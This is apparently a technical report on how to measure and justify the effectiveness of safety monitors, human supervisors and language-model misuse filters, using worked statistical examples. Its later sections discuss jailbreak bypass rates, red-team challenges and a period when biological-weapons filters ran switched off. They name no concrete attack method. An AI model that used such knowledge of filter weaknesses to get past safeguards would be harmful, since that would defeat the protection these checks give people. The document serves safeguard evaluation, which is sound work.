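Two invented monitors each have a curve made of two straight lines. Monitor A's curve rises to 80% detection at a 2% false alarm rate, then climbs slowly to 100% detection at 100% false alarms. Monitor B's curve rises to 98% detection at a 20% false alarm rate, then climbs slowly to the same endpoint.

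| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| False alarm rate at 95% detection | 76% | 19% |
| Detection rate at 2% false alarms | 80% | 10% |

The monitors have the same AUROC, and B has a far lower false alarm rate at 95% detection. But if the plant tolerates needless slowdowns in only 2% of encounters, A catches eight times as many misses as B, and B cannot reach the required 62.5%.

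When failures are rare, even a false alarm rate of 2% can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. In 1,000 encounters with 2 misses, monitor A flags 1.6 misses on average and causes 20 needless slowdowns, more than twelve for every miss it flags.

A claim about a monitor needs a detection rate and a false alarm rate measured at the same fixed threshold. The team should set the threshold on one set of encounters and measure the rates on another. If it chooses the threshold that flags 95% of the misses in the test set, the 95% detection rate is a result of that choice, and the rate on new encounters may be lower.

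### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Once a team has fixed the threshold, it can calculate the three metrics that Guerin and colleagues propose. Their general definitions use two quantities, the safety and the mission progress that follow from each output, both averaged over the operating domain:

- **Safety gain** is the average safety with the monitor minus the average safety without it.
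- **Residual hazard** is the average safety with a perfect model minus the average safety with the real model and its monitor.
- **Availability cost** is the average mission progress without the monitor minus the average progress with it.

If all errors are equally dangerous and all needless rejections are equally undesirable, the metrics reduce to counts. Suppose a team tests a model and its monitor on 1,000 images.

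| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is wrong** | 30 | 20 |
| **Model is right** | 95 | 855 |

The safety gain, which is the absolute reduction r₀ − r₁ from the section on effectiveness claims, is 30/1,000, or 0.03. The residual hazard, r₁, is 20/1,000, or 0.02. Their sum, 0.05, is the hazard without the monitor, r₀. The detection probability is the safety gain divided by that sum, or 60%. The availability cost is 95/1,000, or 0.095.

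These counts are reliable only to the extent that all errors are equally dangerous. Guerin and colleagues give the example of a car that reads road signs, where mistaking a limit of 30 for a limit of 20 is much less serious than mistaking a stop sign for a limit of 30. The general definitions let a team weight such errors differently.

### Three monitors on a landing approach

The landing study mentioned earlier, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applies the three metrics to a network that finds the runway in synthetic images from Google Earth Studio. Only 64% of the 12,212 images in the public training set lay inside the operating domain, so the researchers removed the rest. They tested the network on 2,212 images of 79 runways that it had not seen in training. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a box that didn't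 match one. A match required an IoU of at least 0.7.

They built one monitor of each kind:

- The operating-domain monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach, for example a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles.
- The OOD monitor measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
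- The error monitor records the values in the network's last layer for correct detections in training, groups them and draws a boundary around each group. It raises an alarm if a new detection falls outside every boundary.

The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published results. The last column gives the average safety gain a monitor would achieve by rejecting the same number of images at random.

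| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of errors rejected | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Operating domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 0.041 |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 0.039 |
| Error | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 0.021 |
| Operating domain + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 0.070 |
| Operating domain + error | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 0.056 |
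| OOD + error | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 0.055 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 0.082 |

Together, the three monitors reject about half of the errors, but they do so by rejecting 41% of all images. Rejecting that many images at random would also remove 41% of the errors. Only the error monitor does clearly better than chance on these images; its gain is almost twice that of random rejection. The monitors' separate gains add up to 0.127, but their combined gain is only 0.097 because they catch some of the same errors.

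The comparison is slightly biased against the operating-domain monitor. Every image it rejects lies outside the network's intended operating conditions, so the aircraft should not use the network's output for that image even when the output is correct. Counting those rejections as lost availability overstates how much the monitor reduces availability.

The researchers then corrupted the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. They left out the operating-domain monitor because the corruption does not affect the aircraft's position. The results for six of the fifteen combinations show how much the effect varies.

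| Corruption | Hazard without monitor | Errors rejected by OOD monitor | Its availability cost | Errors rejected by error monitor | Its availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, mild | 0.319 | 100% | 0.679 | 12% | 0.114 |
| Noise, severe | 0.816 | 100% | 0.184 | 6% | 0.085 |
| Brightness, severe | 0.605 | 100% | 0.395 | 34% | 0.098 |
| Fog, mild | 0.242 | 37% | 0.311 | 21% | 0.076 |
| Fog, severe | 0.293 | 96% | 0.666 | 27% | 0.090 |
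| Frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 16% | 0.134 | 16% | 0.108 |

The OOD monitor catches every error in noisy images because it rejects practically all of them. With mild noise, the network would have been right on 68% of those images. The researchers consider this acceptable because such corruption is rare. That is reasonable for a sudden sensor fault, but an operator whose camera is always slightly noisy would have no landing aid. With medium frosted blur, the network fails on 39% of images, and neither monitor catches more than a sixth of the errors.

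The error monitor did best on the original images but does worst on noisy ones. It relies on the network's internal activity, which the noise disturbs, so the researchers recommend using the OOD monitor to filter out corrupted images before the network processes them. They also conclude that the availability of such systems is still too low for safety-critical use. They scored each image separately, so the results show whether the monitors flag errors, but not whether the aircraft could respond in time.

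### All errors or only hazardous ones

Salvi and colleagues included a random monitor in their experiment. They ran an object detector on street photographs and tested five monitors that use information such as the weather, time of day and image contrast. They scored the monitors on all missed objects, and then only on missed cars in a region directly ahead, where a miss could lead to a collision. The shares in the table are calculated from their safety gains and residual hazards.

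| Monitor | Share of all misses flagged | Availability cost | Share of hazardous misses flagged | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51% | 0.24 | 40% | 0.43 |
| Naive Bayes | 39% | 0.21 | 38% | 0.39 |
| Decision tree | 47% | 0.21 | 23% | 0.40 |
| Neural network | 7% | 0.05 | 85% | 0.77 |
| Fuzzy rules | 4% | 0.01 | 0% | 0.03 |

The neural network looks almost useless when judged on all misses and excellent when judged on hazardous ones, but it achieves the 85% by rejecting more than three quarters of all images. Salvi and colleagues developed the monitor with fuzzy rules and judge it effective because it leaves a similar residual hazard with a much smaller loss of availability. However, it flagged none of the hazardous misses. They argue that there was little left to gain because they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable. If so, the low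 residual hazard is due to the restricted operating domain, and the test gives no evidence that the monitor adds anything.

The figures for hazardous misses are also uncertain, because the roughly 2,300 test images contained only about ten. An assessor could have found another problem by adding the published columns for safety gain and residual hazard. Their sum is the hazard without a monitor, so it should be the same for every monitor tested with the same detector on the same images. Here it ranges from 0.40 to 0.47 for all misses, which suggests that the monitors were not all tested under the same conditions.

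### The monitor and its model as a pair

Guerin and colleagues warn that their metrics apply only to a monitor paired with one specific model and operating domain. A team could save a great deal of testing by measuring a monitor's effectiveness once and multiplying the share of failures it doesn't prevent by each new model's failure rate, but only if the monitor's effectiveness stayed the same across models.

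But as with the dazzle monitor, overall effectiveness is the average effectiveness across kinds of failure, weighted by how often the model produces each kind. Suppose the factory monitor and slowdown together prevent 85% of the misses in blurred images and 10% of the misses of people half hidden behind pallets. The table shows misses per 1,000 encounters for detector 3.4 and two invented successors.

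| Detector | Misses, blurred | Misses, half hidden | All misses | Share prevented | Hazardous misses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 62.5% | 0.75 |
| 3.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 40% | 0.60 |
| 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 33% | 0.87 |

Detector 3.6 misses 35% fewer people than detector 3.4, but the vehicle is more dangerous with it and no longer meets its target. A team that reused the old figure of 62.5% would expect 0.49 hazardous misses per 1,000 encounters.

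Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, produced the same effect in a driving simulator. They saved a learned driving controller at five stages of its training and sent each version on the same 2,400 trips. The monitor used a laser scanner and ordinary software to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking. They tested it by replaying the trips:

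1. The controller drives without the monitor until it crashes or arrives, and the simulator records its actions.
2. The simulator replays the trip with the monitor running. Until two seconds before the crash, it records the monitor's alarms but does not let them brake the car.
3. In the last two seconds, an alarm brakes the car. If the car no longer crashes, the monitor has succeeded.

Coverage here means the share of crashes that the monitor prevents. It depends on every step from the flag to the safe state, because an alarm that comes too late to stop the car does not count as a success.

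| Traffic | Controller | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Version 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Version 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Version 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Version 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, version 5 alone crashed 26% less often than version 2, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. Combining version 5's crash rate with version 2's coverage gives a predicted average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre over the four traffic levels tested. The actual average was 0.174, so the prediction was 39% too low.

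The simulated car was far worse than any a manufacturer would put on the road, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, without estimating how common it is. The test design also favours the monitor. If false alarms could brake the car throughout the trip, it might never reach the situation in which it crashed, and the test could not show whether the monitor would have prevented that crash. Disabling the brakes until the last two seconds avoids this but also rules out crashes that the monitor causes, such as a car behind running into one that brakes on a false alarm. With version 5 in normal traffic, the monitor raised a false alarm in 0.6% of simulation steps, or about one every 17 seconds at ten steps per second, although consecutive alarms may belong to the same event. A team would need a second set of runs, with the brakes enabled throughout, to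 measure the harm and lost availability that false alarms cause.

Terrosi and colleagues seek an argument that a better controller never makes the vehicle less safe. The weighted average supports a limited version of this argument. If the monitor's effectiveness against each kind of failure stays the same and no kind becomes more frequent, the residual hazard cannot rise. Detector 3.5 meets this condition, but detector 3.6 does not because it misses more half-hidden people. The factory team can therefore identify possible problems by comparing how often the old and new detectors make each kind of miss. It still has to measure the residual hazard of the new pair, since retraining may also change how well the monitor recognises misses of the same kind. Such changes are especially likely when an error monitor depends on the detector's internal activity. Salvi and colleagues designed their monitor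 so that a team can update it whenever it retrains the detector, but each updated monitor needs its own test.

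## Measures that depend on people: human supervision and misuse filters

Stored data cannot establish the effect of human supervision or a misuse filter, because the effect depends on what people do once the measure is in place. A supervisor may stop looking closely at a component that is almost always right, and a user whose request a filter has blocked can try again. Testers can replay the same recording with and without a runtime monitor, by contrast, because the people in the recording do not react to the monitor.

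### What a claim about a supervisor has to state

Suppose the factory uses a supervisor instead of the monitor. The supervisor sits in a control room, watches camera pictures from ten vehicles with the detector's boxes drawn on them, and can slow any vehicle to 0.3 metres per second. The effectiveness claim then has two parts, the share of the detector's misses that the supervisor notices and corrects in time, and the share of correct outputs that the supervisor overrules. Here are invented results for 50,000 encounters.

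| | Encounters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Detector misses the person | 100 | |
| Supervisor notices the miss | 75 | 75% of misses |
| Supervisor slows the vehicle in time | 60 | 60% of misses |
| Detector is right | 49,900 | |
| Supervisor slows the vehicle anyway | 250 | 0.5% of correct outputs |

The remaining 40 misses amount to 0.8 per 1,000 encounters, just above the target of 0.75. A team that counted every miss the supervisor noticed as prevented would report 0.5 and conclude that the vehicle was safe. The supervisor has little time to act, because at 1.5 metres per second the vehicle covers the ten metres of an encounter in under seven seconds.

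Wrongly overruling the detector only wastes time in the factory, but in medicine it can be more dangerous than wrongly accepting its output. A doctor who dismisses a tumour that the software correctly marked may leave a patient untreated, so a claim about a doctor's supervision has to count both kinds of mistake as possible harm.

### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking it. A supervisor who sees no detection box may assume that nobody is there, even when a person is visible in the picture. The same bias can lead a supervisor to stop the vehicle for a stack of pallets that the detector has labelled a person.

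Loss of vigilance is a separate problem. People find it hard to keep watching closely for hours when there is almost nothing to find. If the ten vehicles together have 50 encounters an hour, the detector misses somebody about once in ten hours, and nearly half of eight-hour shifts pass without a miss.

A better detector can therefore make the supervisor less effective. Suppose the team halves the detector's misses to 1 per 1,000 encounters, and the supervisor, who now sees a miss only every 20 hours, catches 30% of them instead of 60%. The residual hazard falls only from 0.8 to 0.7 per 1,000. If the supervisor caught only 10%, the hazard would rise to 0.9, higher than with the old detector. Terrosi and colleagues found that a monitor's coverage changed when a retrained controller made different errors. A supervisor's coverage can change even if the errors are of the same kind, just because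 there are fewer of them. The claim has to state the error rate at which the team measured the supervisor's performance, and it no longer applies if that rate changes much.

### What a convincing trial needs

An easy way to test a supervisor is to show volunteers 200 recorded encounters, 40 of which contain a miss, and count how many misses they catch. But when one encounter in five contains a miss, people look for them. The trial therefore shows whether people can recognise a miss when they expect one, which is useful for designing the display. It probably overstates how many they will catch in the eighth hour of a quiet shift.

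In a trial at the real error rate, the team needs about 1,000 hours of supervision, or 125 shifts, to observe 100 misses. If the supervisors correct 60 of them, the usual 95% interval for the correction rate is still about 50% to 70%, which is too wide to show whether they meet the factory's required 62.5%.

The conditions have to be realistic in other ways too. The participants should be the people who will do the job, with as many vehicles to watch and phone calls to answer as they would have at work. The video must run at normal speed, and a correction should count only if it would have slowed the vehicle in time. The team also needs to test several supervisors. If one catches 80% of the misses and another 40%, their average of 60% is a poor prediction of how many a third would catch.

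Planting errors shortens the trial. The software could hide the box around a person on the supervisor's screen while the vehicle still reacts to that person, so nobody is in danger. Airports do something similar when they insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. One planted miss per shift would give the team 125 extra observations in 125 shifts, but it would also more than double the number of misses a supervisor sees, which may keep the supervisor more alert than usual. The site can avoid this objection by continuing to plant errors after the trial. The planted errors are then part of the safety measure, and the claim has to include them.

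### Three figures for a misuse filter

A misuse filter is a classifier that checks users' requests to a language model, the model's answers, or both, and blocks those that could help someone do harm. A claim about a filter's effectiveness needs three figures: the share of harmful requests it blocks, the share of harmless requests it refuses, and the amount of computation it adds.

The share of harmful requests that a filter blocks can overstate its benefit, because developers also train the model to refuse such requests. Blocking a request that the model would have refused prevents no additional harm compared with using the same model without the filter. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) sent each harmful request eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, and counted the request as answered if the model complied at least once. Karne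 then set each filter to flag 1% of a large sample of harmless requests. The filters flagged refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones.

In one of Karne's sets of 647 requests, the model answered 340. Meta's filter Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the whole set but only 4% of those 340, so the usual whole-set figure overstates its benefit almost fourfold. The filter WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 on the same set but flagged only 47% of the requests the model answered. As with the factory monitors, a high AUROC is little help in judging the filter's benefit.

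### Anthropic's filters and their successors

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a pair of filters that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trained from a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The filters refused 0.38% of real traffic and added an estimated 23% to the cost of running the model, based on the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that each filter reads and produces. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that the company invited 405 people to try to defeat an early version. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to most questions in a forbidden field.

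*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares an older system of this kind with three successors. All of them target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a bypass is serious if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious bypasses found | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
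|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate filters for questions and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, costlier one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The production version needs little extra compute because its first stage reuses calculations that the model makes anyway and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate filter. The cost column is relative to the older filters, not to the model. If the older filters added 23% to the model's compute, as the 2025 filters did, the production version adds about 0.8%.

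Cunningham and colleagues compare the production version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, an improvement by a factor of more than seven. But the older system in their own comparison had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the production version's rate is about a third lower than that. Two of the other systems refused less often than the production version.

The drop in cost is beyond doubt, but the gain in robustness is only likely, because the figures for bypasses are the weakest of the three. Testers found one serious bypass of the production version in 198,000 attempts. If it were exactly as easy to defeat as the older system, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests.

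The rate per 1,000 attempts depends on how testers work, so it is not the share of harmful requests that get through. A tester who sends a hundred near-identical attempts lowers the rate even though the filter is no stronger.

### What an average hides

Anthropic still uses filters trained from written rules, and these can affect some users, such as biologists, far more than others. When a filter stops a request to Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, a less capable model handles it instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever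 seen*, even the question "What is protein?" set off the filter at first.

In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology filter and reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. It checked that the new filter still generally triggers on harmful content but did not publish how often it does. An assessor can conclude that the filter reduces availability much less than before, but not whether the residual hazard stayed the same. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer false alarms than for Fable 5 at launch, but more than for Opus 5, a less capable model. It also reports no evidence of a critical-severity bypass.

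Another way to express what a filter achieves is to measure the capability that remains. Anthropic reports that with its cybersecurity filters on, Fable 5 performs about as well on cyber tests as Opus 4.8, the weaker model that takes over. This is close to a statement about risk because it describes what an attacker could get from the system, but it holds only for people whose requests resemble those in the tests.

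All these figures also apply only when the filter is running. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, relays the company's account that about 50,000 people had access and that the same setting turned off both blocking and logging. A later search of the transcripts flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing.

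No test set could have revealed the gap, because the gap would not have changed the filter's performance on it. The share of all harmful requests that a filter blocks is the share it screens multiplied by its block rate on those it screens. A filter that screens 90% of harmful requests and blocks 99% of those stops about 89% of the total. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting safeguards separately for each major way a company offers a model, along with false alarms on harmless requests. That is sensible, but such a list could easily have omitted the contractors' platforms because they were not a product.

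### When users adapt

A stored set of harmful requests records what people asked before they encountered this filter. Suppose the filter blocks 95% of such a set, and each new attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through. Someone who makes 20 attempts then has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who makes 50 has a 92% chance. Real users may do better because they learn from each refusal and can share what worked. The developers may also have trained the filter on similar examples, in which case the 95% was too high even before users adapted.

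Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that monitoring a filter's block rate on live traffic doesn't reveal the harmful requests it misses, because these count as ordinary traffic and leave the rate unchanged. They propose claiming instead that the share of the filter's verdicts that agree with the operator's written policy stays above a floor even as traffic changes. High agreement can be misleading when harm is rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a filter that lets everything through agrees with the policy 99.9% of the time. Sandoval and Topcu estimate missed harm and needless blocking separately, and a claim should set a limit for each.

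Expert testers adapt, so their results can support a claim about how much effort it takes to get past a filter. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an earlier filter for questions about chemical weapons, 339 people got past the filter on the first of eight questions, but only four got past it on all eight. Those four each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, with an average of 50 hours.

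The 50-hour average leaves out everyone who tried and failed, so it does not show how much effort it takes to defeat the filter. If the other 335 people had spent ten hours each, the group would have spent about 890 hours per success. This effort per success is the relevant figure for a lone attacker. But if someone publishes a working method, nobody else has to find it, so the relevant figure is then the time until the first person succeeds.

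Anthropic lists reasons the result may not apply to the filters it deployed. The deployed filters were smaller and set to refuse fewer harmless requests, attackers may need answers to easier questions, and testers will get better with practice.

A bug bounty, a standing reward for reporting weaknesses, keeps testing going after release. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. The maximum works out to $520 an hour if the work takes 50 hours. A year without reports is weak evidence if skilled people could earn more elsewhere, so a claim that relies on a lack of reports should state the reward and how many people took part.

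Response time determines how long people can exploit a discovered weakness. Anthropic says it can often adjust a filter in one to ten days, while fixing a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months. Suppose people find two universal jailbreaks a year, and the company needs 20 days to notice each one and ten to fix it. People can then bypass the filter for 60 days a year, or 16% of the time. If the company notices each jailbreak in two days, this falls to 24 days, or 7%. Reporting only the repair time would therefore be misleading, since in the slower case most of the exposure comes before the repair starts.

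The importance of a temporary gap in a misuse filter depends on the harm. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon, so a gap of a few days would help them little. But a quick repair comes too late if one good answer is enough to cause the harm.

### From test results to a risk claim

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, proposes a procedure for getting from such results to a judgement. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps:

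1. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes.
2. It lists the safeguards, including those that keep attackers from getting access and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. It collects evidence, such as expert testing and results on stored datasets, and has outsiders gather or assess some of it.
4. It plans regular reassessment.
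5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so.

The written justification in the last step links the test to the risk. The procedure makes it hard to present a block rate without saying what it is supposed to prove, but it doesn't determine how high the rate has to be.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, fill that gap with a calculation. Paid testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer plots the number of answers against the hours spent. The testers keep their accounts when they do something that would get a user banned, but the developer adds the time that a ban would cost. The resulting curve gives E(r), the extra time needed to get r answers past the safeguards. If a person would make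 Q requests a day without safeguards, then

p_with( r/Q + E(r) ) = p_without( r/Q )

where p is the probability of causing the harm after a given amount of time. The safeguards don't make success impossible in this model. They make it take longer, and some people give up.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a harmful project needs 60 answers, a person asks for two a day, and evading the safeguards takes one extra day per answer. The project then takes 90 days instead of 30. Suppose also that anyone who completes it has a 5% chance of success, and that experts estimate 40 people a year would persist for 30 days and ten for 90.

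| | Days needed | People who persist | Expected successes per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | – | – | 0.3 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 40 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The safeguards remove 88% of the risk that the assistant adds. If the developer tolerates 0.25 additional successes a year, it can release the assistant. But if 12 people rather than ten would persist for 90 days, the assistant adds 0.3 successes a year, which is over the limit. The testers can measure the extra 60 days, but they can only guess how many people would put up with them, and an error of two people would change the decision.

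Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this. They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and want developers to choose cautious values. The argument requires testers who are more skilled than the novices it is about, have at least the same resources and are well paid for success. It also depends on continued testing after release and a commitment to bring the risk back down within a month of seeing it rise towards the limit. In their simulation, which uses illustrative settings, a month is fast enough because the risk takes three months to cross the limit after the safeguards suddenly fail completely. They say the approach does not suit harms that need only a few requests.

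Anthropic, by contrast, states in its 2025 report that nobody can yet quantify the risk of catastrophic harm by this route with confidence, and argues only that the safeguards put significant obstacles in the most likely paths. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes the published evidence for such safeguards as decent, but not a full safety case. Anthropic's caution about the final figure is justified, since no statistics exist on how many people would persist. Clymer's model is still useful for finding which guess the conclusion depends on. A developer who doesn't trust its output can claim only that skilled testers needed a given number of hours under stated conditions, and leave the step from that result to risk as an explicit assumption.

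The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of bypasses uses the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find the flaw then would have been serious, but every scanner now detects it, so the same answer from the same model would score zero. In Clymer's model, the expected successes without an AI assistant rise as other tools improve, so a developer has to re-estimate them even if its own filter has not changed.

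## How much test data a claim needs, and how faulty data weakens it

A team can estimate a monitor's detection probability only from cases in which the model fails, and a good model rarely fails. If the factory team records 50,000 encounters, about 100 contain a missed person. The team can use the other 49,900 to count false alarms, but not to estimate the share of misses that the monitor flags.

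### How many failures a test needs

Suppose a team wants to claim that its monitor flags at least 99% of failures. If the true share is 99%, the chance that the monitor flags all n failures in a test is 0.99ⁿ, and if the true share is lower, so is the chance. For 95% confidence, a monitor that falls short of the claim may pass the test at most 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

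The team therefore needs 299 failures, and the monitor must flag every one.

| Claimed detection probability | Failures needed, all flagged | Inputs at a failure rate of 0.002 | Inputs at a failure rate of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 14,500 | 290,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 150,000 | 3 million |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 1.5 million | 30 million |

At the factory's rate of 50 encounters an hour, 150,000 encounters take about 3,000 hours, and 3 million take almost seven years of round-the-clock operation. The claim about the monitor therefore becomes harder to support as the detector improves, even though the vehicle becomes safer.

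Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the monitor flags every failure in the test. A monitor that flags 99.5% of failures, and so misses only half as many as the claim allows, has a 22% chance of flagging all 299. To allow the monitor one miss, the team needs 473 failures.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that classical confidence measures how unlikely the observed success would be if the claim were false. A 95% confidence level therefore does not mean that the claim about the monitor has a 95% probability of being true.

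Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to fatal crashes. American drivers cause about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, so an automated car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it does at least as well. They concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about fatalities and injuries. Strigini (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the calculation also assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same throughout. Monthly software updates would break that assumption long before the test ended.

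### Two calculations from one factory test

In the factory team's 50,000 encounters, the detector misses 100 people and the monitor flags 78 of those misses. In a separate test of the slowdown, the vehicle slows in time in all 59 braking trials. Taken at face value, these results give a rate of 0.44 hazardous misses per 1,000 encounters, below the target of 0.75.

But these figures all come from samples, so the team calculates a 95% confidence bound for each. The upper bound on a rate is the value at which the observed count or a lower one would occur only 5% of the time, and the lower bound is the value at which the observed count or a higher one would occur only 5% of the time.

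| Quantity | Test result | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| Misses per 1,000 encounters | 100 in 50,000 | At most 2.36 |
| Share of misses flagged | 78 of 100 | At least 70% |
| Share of alarms followed by a timely slowdown | 59 of 59 | At least 95% |
| Unflagged misses per 1,000 encounters | 22 in 50,000 | At most 0.63 |
| Flagged misses per 1,000 encounters | 78 in 50,000 | At most 1.88 |

The obvious calculation multiplies the worst cases in the first three rows:

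2.36 × (1 − 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.79 per 1,000

The vehicle fails because the test cannot rule out a baseline of 2.36 misses per 1,000. The monitor and slowdown prevent at least 66.5% of misses, which is more than the required 62.5%, but that requirement assumed a baseline of 2 misses per 1,000. At a baseline of 2.36, preventing 66.5% is not enough.

The team could instead add up the ways in which a miss becomes hazardous. Either the monitor doesn't flag it, which happens at most 0.63 times per 1,000 encounters, or the monitor flags it and the vehicle doesn't slow in time, which happens at most 1.88 × 0.05, or about 0.09 times:

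0.63 + 0.09 = 0.72 per 1,000

The vehicle now passes on the same data. The multiplication was too pessimistic because it combined an unusually high miss rate with an unusually low detection probability, which together imply up to 0.71 unflagged misses per 1,000. The team had counted the unflagged misses, and 22 in 50,000 gives a tighter bound of 0.63 per 1,000.

Neither result has the 95% confidence stated in the factory's effectiveness claim. Each calculation uses three bounds, and each bound can be wrong 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one is wrong may be as high as 15%, and the joint confidence is at least 85%. To reach 95% jointly, the team can calculate each bound at 98.3%, but then the second method gives 0.82 and the vehicle fails again. With 150 successful braking trials instead of 59, the result would be 0.74. The 91 extra trials are much cheaper than thousands of further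 encounters.

The team could do better still by counting hazardous misses directly, letting the vehicle respond to each alarm during the 50,000 encounters. That needs only one bound, which can use all of the permitted 5% error. The vehicle would pass with up to 27 hazardous misses, which leaves room for five late slowdowns on top of the 22 unflagged misses. However, the vehicle would have to drive towards people it hasn't detected, so the team would need dummies or some other protection that doesn't change the outcome.

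A team should therefore measure the event in its claim as directly as it safely can, and split it into parts only where it has to. Measuring the residual hazard also avoids the problem in the previous table, because a better detector makes it easier to show that hazardous misses are rare. The team still needs the monitor's flags to show how much of the safety is due to the monitor.

Both calculations are legitimate, but a team that tries both and reports the one that passes gives itself two chances to pass. It has to choose the method, the confidence level and the number of encounters before it sees the results. If the number of encounters isn't fixed, the team could keep testing until a lucky stretch brought the bound below 0.75.

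### Video frames and other correlated samples

The calculations so far apply only if the tests are independent. Suppose a team films ten missed people for three seconds each, at ten frames per second, and the monitor flags all 300 frames. Three hundred independent successes would support the 99% claim, but if the monitor flags a person either in every frame or in none, the team has only ten independent results. Ten successes out of ten support a detection probability of only 74% at 95% confidence.

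Real frames usually fall somewhere in between. If each person appears in m frames and ρ is the correlation between frames of the same person, a common approximation for the effective number of samples is:

effective samples = frames / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 30 frames per person and a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the 300 frames are worth about 19 independent ones. But a team cannot estimate ρ when every frame has the same result. It is safer to count each encounter once and check whether the encounters are independent, because fifty encounters on one foggy morning may all fail for the same reason.

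Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that failures cluster because the inputs that cause them tend to lie close together, and a system's surroundings can keep producing such inputs for a while. They model this with the overall probability of failure, x, and the probability λ that one failure follows another. If λ equals x, successive tests are independent. If the factory detector fails in 0.2% of encounters but in 30% of those straight after a failure, the correlation between neighbouring encounters is about 0.3.

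Salako and Zhao (2022) warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even a slight correlation between tests can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

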